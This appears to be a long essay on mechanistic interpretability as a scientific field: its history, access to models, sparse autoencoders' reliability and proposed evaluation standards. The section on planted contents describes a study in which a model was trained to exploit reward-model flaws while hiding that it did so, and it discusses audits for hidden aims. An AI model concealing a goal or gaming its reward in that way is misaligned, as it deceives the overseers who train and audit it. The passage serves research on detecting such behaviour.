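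Large models are hard to study even when their weights are public. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each weight needs one byte. A common type of processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory would need at least 13 of them just to hold the weights, and more to store activations. Goodfire collected activations from a model of this size in early 2026, but few university groups could afford to do the same.

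The National Science Foundation paid for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a facility at Northeastern University that keeps large open models running on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment on her own machine and sends it over the internet. The facility runs the model, makes her changes to its activations during the run, and returns only the numbers she asked for. Many people can use one copy of the model at once, much as astronomers share a telescope.

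Neither tool opens a closed model. The developers of most of the strongest ones let outsiders send text and receive text, and sometimes show how probable the model considered a few of the possible next words. The differences matter for what a researcher can test:

| Access | What she can examine | What she can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface to a closed model | Its output, and sometimes a few probabilities | How it behaves on chosen inputs |
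| Open weights | All weights and activations | Whether changing a unit or feature changes the output |
| Fully open model | Also the training data, code and earlier versions | When a feature formed, and which training examples produced it |
| Agreement to work inside a company | Whatever the company allows | Possibly all of these, within the agreed scope |

Researchers can do much more with a fully open model, one whose training data and code are published along with its weights. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle that releases such models, describes how Goodfire used them in 2026 to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and test ways to correct it. Goodfire could not have traced the behaviour to those examples with only the final weights.

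Outsiders cannot replicate a company's published research on its own closed models. Anthropic described features in Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. Other researchers could apply the same methods to open models to test whether they work in general, but could not check whether Anthropic had described those two models correctly. Most seismologists were similarly unable to check the secret estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields.

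Access to the finished model would not be enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught some recent incidents, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. Companies have reasons to restrict access, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and rivals could learn from its training data. Bringing outsiders into a secure office avoids much of that risk, but only a few dozen people can work this way at first, and each needs the company's permission.

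### Could the field manage without its main patrons?

A field is self-sustaining if it can attract money and people without depending on one small group of funders or researchers. Finding people no longer seems to be the main difficulty for the study of network internals. They come from several disciplines and countries, the training materials are free, and a newcomer can produce a result within months. Mullins would probably place the field between a cluster, which has a few recognised centres, and a specialty, which regularly trains people for its own posts.

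The field is not yet self-sustaining in money or access. If Anthropic closed its team and investors lost interest in Goodfire, most of the best-paid jobs could disappear within a year or two. University researchers would carry on, because the methods are published and nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Computer science departments would probably keep hiring some of these researchers. The *Alignment Journal* would have to find new donors once its first grants ran out, and even if it did, much descriptive work on internals would still lack a journal of its own.

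The remaining field would be a modest academic subject, about as secure as cognitive science and with more experiments to run. Its members could keep improving their methods on open models but would have no right to try them on the closed systems that most worry safety researchers. Permanent university posts would give them job security, and a lasting right of access, which no company could withdraw after an unfavourable report, would let them study the closed systems.

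## Disputes over who studies network internals and how

The people who use these journals, courses and tools have not always seen one another as colleagues. Some came to network internals from language processing and others from AI safety, and for several years the two groups did similar research but published it in different places. Other researchers want a mathematical theory of training, and philosophers have joined the argument over what counts as an explanation.

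### Two communities with one subject

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the language and safety researchers came to work separately. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both worked on the language side, and they tell the story partly from that side's point of view.

Language researchers had been probing networks and examining single units since about 2016, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

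That year Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the Circuits articles, which were about image networks. Most people who tried to explain these networks then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, but other researchers were growing sceptical of the maps. Olah wanted a name that distinguished work on circuits from work on saliency. His group moved to language models in 2021, where others were already pursuing much the same goals.

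Many of the people who followed him came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. Many had come to believe that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding it might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the wider alignment community opposed publishing at all, fearing it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers therefore didn't know that this community was growing, and its members may have thought the language researchers weren't interested.

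The two groups clashed when the newer one began to publish at academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, complained on social media that one paper had ignored about five years of research on its subject. Another researcher joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 people were using the word in at least four ways, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe:

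| Sense | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by the newer, safety-minded community |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models |

Suppose a researcher notices that the quotation unit described earlier is active whenever the text is inside a quotation. Her work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. To meet the narrow technical definition, she also has to change the unit's activation and show that the output changes. Whether her work is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who her colleagues are. In the broad cultural sense, it would count even if she only made saliency maps, which Olah coined the term to exclude.

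Some researchers want a stricter technical definition, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. That would rule out one of the field's best-known findings, the induction head. When a model is given "A B A B A", some components locate an earlier A and others identify what followed it, so the model predicts B. This account covers only part of the path, because it does not explain how the model detects that the text is repeating or how it turns the result into a prediction.

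The cultural senses of "mechanistic" led to some odd classifications. In activation patching, a researcher records an activation while the network processes one text, inserts it while the network processes another, and checks whether the output changes. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper that used it to edit a model, but he classed that paper as non-mechanistic. Two other groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

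Confusion over names makes earlier work harder to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science, a large database of academic papers, and found 960 publications from 2024 on "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". Much of the missing work was on blogs, which the database does not cover, or used other names. A newcomer who searches for one label will miss most of the earlier work.

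### An old problem under a new name

In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, gave a detailed example of repeated work, the study of units that respond to several unrelated things. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had studied this behavior in 2012 under the name "entanglement", and many papers followed. In 2016 another group used "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe how a network represents words with several meanings.

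Casper concluded that Olah's group and researchers studying entanglement had been working on the same problem under different names. In 2017, Olah's group described units that respond to several unrelated features. In a 2020 article, it called these units "polysemantic" and also used the term "superposition". According to Casper, that article mentioned the work on entanglement only briefly and cited none of it. In 2022, some researchers from Olah's group tried to separate the features by making units in a layer compete with one another. AlexNet, a 2012 image network, had already used a form of competition between units.

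He also thought Olah's group had known about the older research, and he found the group's 2022 discussion much more thorough. But the group's readers may not have known about the older work. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists on language models with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could read everything on the list without learning about earlier research.

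The newer community had some good reasons to start afresh. Circuit analysis was new for image networks. In language models, earlier researchers had mostly described predictable attention heads (the components that move information between words) individually, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that supporters argued such detailed accounts gave deeper insight than the older methods. Commenters on Casper's post added that restating an old question in new terms can be useful, and that solving toy problems has often led to theories that work on real ones.

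But language researchers had also learned how their methods fail. Without proper controls, some probes appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations. Probes and sparse autoencoders in the newer work need similar checks, so researchers who ignored the older papers missed relevant warnings. Casper had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects rather than read widely. That may be good advice for learning to run experiments, but a few days of reading takes much less time than repeating someone else's months-long project.

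### How far the groups have merged

Saphra and Wiegreffe thought many language researchers had adopted the word "mechanistic" because it attracted students and grants. A shared label is therefore weak evidence that the groups have merged. Joint papers and shared tests are better evidence, and several have appeared since 2025.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has authors from Google DeepMind and from safety organisations such as Apollo Research, alongside university researchers such as Mor Geva and David Bau. Wiegreffe helped lead *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark that lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks. Using it, they found that sparse autoencoders, which the newer community had taken up enthusiastically, did no better than individual units at locating the variables a model uses in a task. Saphra co-wrote a survey of mechanistic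 interpretability with Barez and colleagues.

Language researchers have also included interpretability research in their own meetings. ACL chose the explainability of language models as the special theme of its 2026 conference, according to its *Main Conference* page. It also published *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people must be able to audit this research before relying on it for safety. BlackboxNLP's 2026 *Call for Papers* invites short papers that repeat established results with better controls, which should make it easier to publish a failed replication.

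The groups still tend to meet separately. BlackboxNLP turned the new benchmark into a public competition in 2025, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three teams entered the part on circuits and one entered the part on variables. The newer community's workshop drew more than 600 people that year, and *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) proposes a third edition for 2026. Most of the hostility seems to have gone, and many people now work with both groups, but a researcher can still build a career in one and rarely meet people from the other.

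### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues proposed a different kind of science in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. One of them, Eric Michaud, had also worked on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The group wants a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, of how training shapes a network. They mostly work with quantities that summarise the whole network, much as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and pressure.

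They think such a theory is possible because nothing about training is hidden. Researchers know the network's design, the data, the goal and the rule for updating the weights, and they can measure every weight at every step. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect one another. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that simple regularities exist anyway:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If every layer only multiplies and adds, and the starting weights are suitable, the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Andrew Saxe, now an editor of the *Alignment Journal*, showed this with colleagues in 2014.
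2. Very large networks can be simpler to describe. With infinitely many units in each layer, theorists can follow the whole population of units and ignore each one. Depending on the size of the starting weights, the network's internal representations either barely change during training or adapt to the data.
3. Some overall measurements follow simple laws. A model's error falls predictably as its size, its data and the computing power used to train it increase. These relations are called scaling laws.
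4. Theory can explain some of the settings that engineers choose. One result shows how to adjust the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, as a network gets wider. Engineers can then tune a small model cheaply and use the same settings for a large one.
5. Different networks often turn out alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting noise.

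They also list seven traits that the finished theory should have. It should be mathematical and fundamental, meaning that it starts from a basic description of training. Its predictions should be easy to test by experiment. It should be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights together, but still intuitive. It should also be useful to engineers and safety researchers, and humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

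The existing results fall well short of this list. Scaling laws are predictive, but researchers have to train some models and fit a curve, because nobody can yet work out from the data and the network's design how fast the error will fall in realistic cases. Simon and colleagues reply to sceptics that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop, and that partial theories are already useful to engineers. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the partial theories will ever combine into one.

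### A law about the whole network

One of the better-understood results concerns sharpness. We can picture the network's error as the height of a landscape in which each position is a possible setting of the weights. Training moves the network downhill. Sharpness measures how strongly the ground curves in its most curved direction, so it is higher in a narrow valley than in a wide one.

Consider a single weight at a distance $x$ from the bottom of a valley with sharpness $s$. The error is $\tfrac{1}{2}sx^2$ and its slope is $sx$. Each training step moves the weight downhill by the slope times the learning rate $\eta$, so the new distance is

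$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta s x = (1 - \eta s)\,x$$

The weight gets closer to the bottom only if $1 - \eta s$ lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive learning rate means $s$ must be less than $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. If the sharpness is 90, each step multiplies the distance by −0.8. The weight jumps to the other side of the valley but lands 20 per cent closer to the bottom. If the sharpness is 110, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is about six times as far away as it started.

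In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of image network, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose to about this limit, $2/\eta$, and then stayed at or just above it. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.02, the sharpness should therefore settle near 100, and with 0.01, near 200.

The calculation assumes a simple valley, so it cannot explain why training doesn't fail once the sharpness passes the limit. Later work found that in a real network's landscape, the growing jumps from side to side also push the weights towards flatter ground, which lowers the sharpness. Theorists still cannot fully explain why the sharpness rises in the first place, and they have not fully extended the account to training on small batches of data, which is how engineers train large models.

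Someone who studies circuits would ask very different questions about the same network, such as how the components of the quotation circuit work together. People can recognise what her answer means, but it may apply to only one model. The sharpness law held for three designs, but nobody can use it to determine whether a network has learned about quotations or is likely to deceive its users.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They expect each field to help the others. For example, interpretability researchers discovered induction heads, and theorists then studied why training produces them. In return, theorists hope to work out when interpretability's usual assumptions hold, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space.

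The comparison describes the fields' different questions well, but it makes learning mechanics sound a little more established than it is. Warren Weaver's biologists borrowed instruments and methods from physics, which was already a working science. Learning mechanics is about as young as interpretability, so interpretability researchers cannot yet rely on it for foundations.

### A natural science of artificial objects

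In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, also compare interpretability to the natural sciences. They call it "The Strange Science" because its objects are man-made and mathematical, yet researchers have to study them by experiment. Unlike physicists, who look for equations to describe what they observe, interpretability researchers already have the equations and run experiments to find out what those equations do.

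On this view, researchers should propose explanations that experiments could refute, rather than collect plausible stories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements on its explanations:

- They concern the model itself, not a larger product that adds search tools or other software.
- They refer to things that really exist in the model, not just to convenient fictions.
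- They follow the causes step by step from input to output.
- They are falsifiable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this definition as an answer to the problem of boundary-work. Its advantage over the cultural definitions is that it judges the research rather than the researcher. But it is narrow. They contrast step-by-step explanations with explanations that appeal to general laws, so a bare statement of the sharpness law would fall outside the field. They stress that research outside their boundary can still be useful, but a journal or funder that used the definition as an entry rule might forget this and reject work the field needs.

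Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for step-by-step causes helps separate a correct explanation from one that only gives the right answers. Suppose someone says that a network adds two numbers by carrying digits, as children do at school. That description will give the right sums even if the network uses a different method. They would accept it only if its intermediate steps also match those inside the network.

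They admit that no explanation is free of assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that only a few features are active at a time. A good explanation also depends on its purpose, since a safety guarantee needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer a model. The whole enterprise depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the methods networks learn. If the conjecture is false for the most capable models, better experimental standards will not be enough to explain them.

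### What philosophers could add

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic interpretability researchers should work closely with philosophers. They begin with the problem of dividing a network into parts. Depending on a researcher's choices, a sparse autoencoder may find one feature for quotations or several finer ones, such as features for dialogue and for newspaper quotes. Researchers often treat this variation as a sign that they have not yet found the true features.

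Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct set of features. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on the problem, without asking which level is the real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put more weight on matching the computation a model performs, though they agree that the best description depends on its purpose. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement, because when two sets of features lead to different predictions about the effect of changing the network, at least one prediction is wrong. Researchers can use whichever set is more convenient if the predictions are always the same.

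A second problem is how to detect lies. In 2023 some researchers trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and said the probes read the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes did not generalise well. They also argued that a state is a belief only if the system uses it to guide what it does. Other researchers then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to check. The philosophers' correction was useful, but language researchers had already criticised probes for finding information that a network may not use, and reading that earlier work might have helped as much.

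Research on introspection is a stronger example, because a philosophical distinction led directly to a new experiment. Early studies measured how accurately language models describe themselves. But a model could be accurate without examining its own states, because its training data may describe similar models. The philosopher Robert Long proposed ways to control for this, then worked with interpretability researchers on a better test. They asked whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. If it could, it probably had some information about itself that an outside observer lacked.

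Williams and colleagues chose their own examples, so these do not show how often philosophy helps. They recommend joint supervision of students, philosophers in residence at laboratories, and reviewers who know both subjects. Joint projects are probably the best approach, because both sides must say exactly what they mean to run an experiment together. A separate community of philosophers of interpretability, with its own journals and vocabulary, could easily repeat the split between language researchers and safety researchers.

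### Which disputes are worth having

The argument over who counts as "mechanistic" has been mostly a waste of effort, since no experiment could settle it. Authors can avoid it by stating what they did, for example that they changed an activation and measured the effect. Reviewers can do more to catch repeated work. If an editor sends each paper to one reviewer from each community, one of them is likely to recognise an old idea under a new name.

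Dividing research between circuits and training is useful because each answers different questions about the same networks. The two kinds of research do not need to merge; cognitive scientists have exchanged ideas for decades without uniting their fields. But safety researchers will sometimes need both. If a circuit appears to make a model deceptive, they will want to know what the circuit does and whether further training would remove it or bring it back.

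## Whether findings about network internals meet scientific standards

Before engineers remove a circuit that seems to make a model deceptive, they need to know that it causes the deception. Sparse autoencoders are a good case for studying how reliable such claims are, because many researchers adopted them within about two years and some then tested them rigorously.

### What sparse autoencoders promised

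Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a network's single units, called neurons, seemed unreadable. In 2023 Anthropic trained one on a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model. The autoencoder produced more than 4,000 features, including ones for things as specific as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge scored samples of features and neurons out of 14 for how clear their meaning was, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the judge couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

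A year later the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One was normally active when a conversation was about the Golden Gate Bridge or San Francisco. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. At the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair, Mark Bissell of Goodfire used the demonstration to show how researchers could go from observing a network to changing it.

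With a complete dictionary of a network's features, a safety team could look up the ones related to deception and monitor them. But the early tests mostly showed that people could name many features and that changing some of them had visible effects. A dictionary could pass both tests and still leave out much of the information in the network, or divide that information differently than the network does.

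### The results that changed minds

In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of sparse autoencoders with a linear probe on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model and flags the prompt if the sum is high enough. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not even fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

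The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts too, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information needed for detection. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. These results helped persuade the team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

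The DeepMind comparison favoured probes in one respect. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to reveal things that nobody had thought of, and the comparison did not measure whether they do. Sparse autoencoders have also had some practical successes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a code-writing task in which researchers controlled a model through its features for regular expressions, a notation for matching patterns in text, and did better than with the alternatives.

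Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired features from different runs by how closely their directions matched. When the autoencoders learned about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. The older autoencoder design, which penalises the sum of the feature strengths, was more stable across runs than the newer one that had largely replaced it.

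If features were the network's natural parts, repeated searches should mostly find the same ones. Each search might be finding a different portion of a much larger true set, but then no single search would produce a complete dictionary of features. Either way, a safety team that found no deception feature could not conclude much from that.

Other researchers tried the method on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. They used a common automatic score that measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. The scores were surprisingly similar to those for trained models. Text itself has patterns, and even a random network preserves some of them, so a feature can be easy to describe even if it reflects nothing the network learned.

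Some of the trouble comes from the training goal itself. Suppose a model represents "inside a quotation" and "from a newspaper" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An autoencoder that uses a separate feature for each pays a penalty of $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$ on a newspaper quotation. It could instead use a single feature that points halfway between the two. By Pythagoras's theorem, that feature needs a strength of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, so the penalty is only

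$$\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general quotation feature learns to stay silent on newspaper quotations. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who monitored the quotation feature would miss those cases, even though its label seemed correct on every example she had looked at.

By 2026 sparse autoencoders had become one tool among several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that most interpretability tools rely on learned features, on directions such as those that probes find, or on separate models that describe activations in words. Goodfire had let the public steer a model through its features but had since deprecated the tool, according to a February 2026 update to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse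 Autoencoders*. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, two Goodfire founders explain why they moved on to the geometry of representations, meaning how a network arranges related concepts in space. Sparse autoencoders still suit exploration, as long as researchers check their findings another way.

### A second crisis, or no paradigm yet?

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who helped introduce sparse autoencoders to the field, thinks these failures fit a familiar pattern. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 post, he argued that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Many of its methods came from there, as did the ideas that networks represent things and spread those representations over many units. In 1959, for example, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the images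 that made a cat's brain cells fire most, much as interpretability researchers look for the text that most activates a feature.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", or smaller paradigms. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution just by showing that a network contained something understandable. The anomaly that ended this wave was that some neurons responded to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with the theory of superposition, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to separate these features.

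The second wave then accumulated anomalies of its own. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries leave features out, while large ones often split them into finer ones. Some concepts seem to need several dimensions, as when a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, and nobody has a general way to tell where such a feature ends. Sharkey described the DeepMind study as decisive when added to the existing problems.

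His proposed solution is parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. The pieces must add up to the original weights, so no mechanism can go missing. Each piece should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any given input. Sharkey's own team works on this method, and he admitted that it was still unproven because it was not yet scalable or robust enough.

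Many others call the field pre-paradigmatic. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that researchers still need a clearer account of a network's units of computation, and that theories about circuits often take those units for granted. Lan and colleagues write that standards for good experiments are still developing and not widely agreed on. Kuhn would expect both complaints before a field has its first paradigm, but he would also expect researchers to question foundations during a crisis.

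Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Sharkey counts a shared set of concepts and methods as a paradigm, while Kuhn, in the chapter discussed earlier, required an achievement that researchers could use as a model for solving further problems. Sharkey also concedes that the field could reasonably be called pre-paradigmatic if we treat it as a branch of machine learning, where it has not been accepted easily.

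Agreement among reviewers could help decide between the two accounts. Several machine learning conferences publish their reviews, so a historian could collect reviews of interpretability papers from about 2019, 2023 and 2026 and measure how often reviewers of the same paper agreed that it had solved its problem. On Sharkey's account, agreement should be high in 2023, when sparse autoencoders were popular, and then fall. If the field has never had a paradigm, agreement should be lower at all three dates than in an established branch of machine learning. Using reviews from the time avoids relying on people's memories of what they once believed.

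Nobody seems to have made this comparison, but a related count gives some support to the pre-paradigmatic view. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77 per cent as proposing a new method and only 11 per cent as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent.

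According to Sharkey, the second wave was well under way during these years. But only 19 per cent of the papers concerned mechanistic interpretability, and a new method can be part of normal science if it fixes a known fault in an old one. Moreover, Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise tools presented as helping users, and they explicitly exempt research on internals that aims at scientific understanding. Users did need help, since 15 of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

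### Standards proposed in 2026

Researchers can improve their standards without settling whether they have a paradigm. Lee and colleagues ask that a claim be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that repeated runs and new inputs point to the same mechanism; and predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to work out how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried.

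They illustrate the problem with a model that translates English into Spanish, where nouns have a gender. Suppose that in all the text a researcher studies, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. She finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine word *el*. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is assuming that doctors are men, or it might represent "male". Both explanations fit her data equally well. To find out which is right, she needs to test the model on a sentence about a male nurse, and she should write down beforehand what each explanation predicts.

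Lee and colleagues then scored four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which people train to decide by way of labelled concepts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show where a model looks in its input | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None passes all three. The scores are judgements, and another group might score some of the maybes differently. The "no" for the reproducibility of sparse autoencoders is among the better supported, because repeating the training produces a partly different set of features.

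Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks had learned to combine mathematical operations, such as reorderings of a list. A third paper later found that each account was partly right, but that the two papers' methods had made their results impossible to compare. If such contradictions can arise with tiny networks and an exact mathematical task, they are probably more common with large models.

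Their remedy is continuous review on a shared website, where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper, and anyone could add to them at any time. Experts would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines. One lesson might be to report several measures of success, since switching measures in activation patching can change which components look important. The site would also record which claims depend on which others, so that when one failed, readers could find every claim that depended on it.

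Lan and colleagues want these guidelines to set minimum requirements and stay open to revision. They also warn against trusting any audit system before people have tested it. Their caution is sensible, since regulators adopted the Ames test before they knew how many carcinogens it missed. But the proposal depends on volunteers doing careful work for little credit, and that kind of work wore out the editors of *Distill*.

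Barez and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme, with five dimensions on which to evaluate a finding:

1. Attribution faithfulness: the components that a method ranks as important really have large effects when researchers change them.
2. Completeness: the explanation covers most of the behaviour.
3. Stability: the finding survives a new random start, different settings or a rewording of the input.
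4. Causal validity: the components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it.
5. Human interpretability: people who read the explanation predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors better than people who don't.

They give formulas for each. For causal validity, let $M$ be the model's normal performance, $M_{\text{off}}$ its performance with the circuit disabled, and $M_{\text{only}}$ its performance with everything except the circuit disabled. Then

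$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{off}}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only}}}{M}$$

Suppose a model gives the closing quotation mark a probability of 80 per cent where one belongs. The probability falls to 20 per cent when the researcher disables the quotation circuit, and to 48 per cent when only that circuit is left running. Necessity is therefore 0.75 (60/80) and sufficiency 0.6 (48/80), so other components must also contribute. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If disabling the circuit lowers the probability of closing quotation marks by 60 percentage points and of closing brackets by 30, specificity is 60/90, or 0.67. The researcher may have found a circuit for closing anything that has been opened, and should rename it accordingly.

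Researchers would make the same measurements on random components of equal size and on simpler methods, and report scores on all five dimensions, including poor ones. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that this requires substantial resources, that human studies are slow and that any passing mark may be arbitrary. Two laboratories could therefore agree that sufficiency is 0.6 and still disagree about whether the circuit explains the behaviour. Fazl Barez also co-wrote the other two proposals, so the three do not show that independent groups have reached the same view.

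### Networks with planted contents

All of these measures compare an explanation with the network's behaviour. A stronger check is to plant something in a network and test whether a method recovers it. This gives the testers ground truth, as seismologists had when they knew exactly where a bomb had gone off.

The most exact way to test an interpretability method is to try it on a network made by converting a short program directly into weights. Researchers at Google DeepMind released a tool for making such networks, Tracr, in 2023. The testers know the purpose of every component, so they can count how many the method gets right. But these networks are small and much tidier than those produced by ordinary training.

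The other approach is to train a model to have a hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained one to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents that described these flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and the model learned to exploit them while hiding that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange text with the model, did not.

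This was an impressive result for an investigation with full access, but it is weaker evidence that any particular method works. Besides using sparse autoencoders, the successful teams questioned the model and searched its training data, which contained the invented documents. A fairer test of methods for studying internals would withhold the training data and include models with nothing hidden, so that teams lose credit for false alarms.

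False alarms matter a great deal when the thing people are looking for is rare. Suppose a method flags 90 per cent of models with a planted secret and 5 per cent of clean ones. If one real model in a hundred has a dangerous hidden aim, the chance that a flagged model is one of them is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 15\%$$

The 90 per cent figure may also not hold for real models. Testers usually plant a secret through brief extra training, which may make it unusually easy to find, whereas a harmful aim that developed over months of ordinary training could be mixed up with everything else the model learned. Methods can also become specialised for the kinds of secret testers tend to plant. Varied secrets, planted at different stages of training by people who did not develop the methods, would reduce these problems, but testers still could not plant examples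 of dangers they haven't thought of.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence that led it to sparse autoencoders, including evidence he had helped collect. A famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats and cars, which seemed unrelated. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the dispute.

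Cammarata thinks neurons usually grow by adding related meanings. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things, so he treats each as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing.

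*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper, followed on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

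They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. Replacing a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

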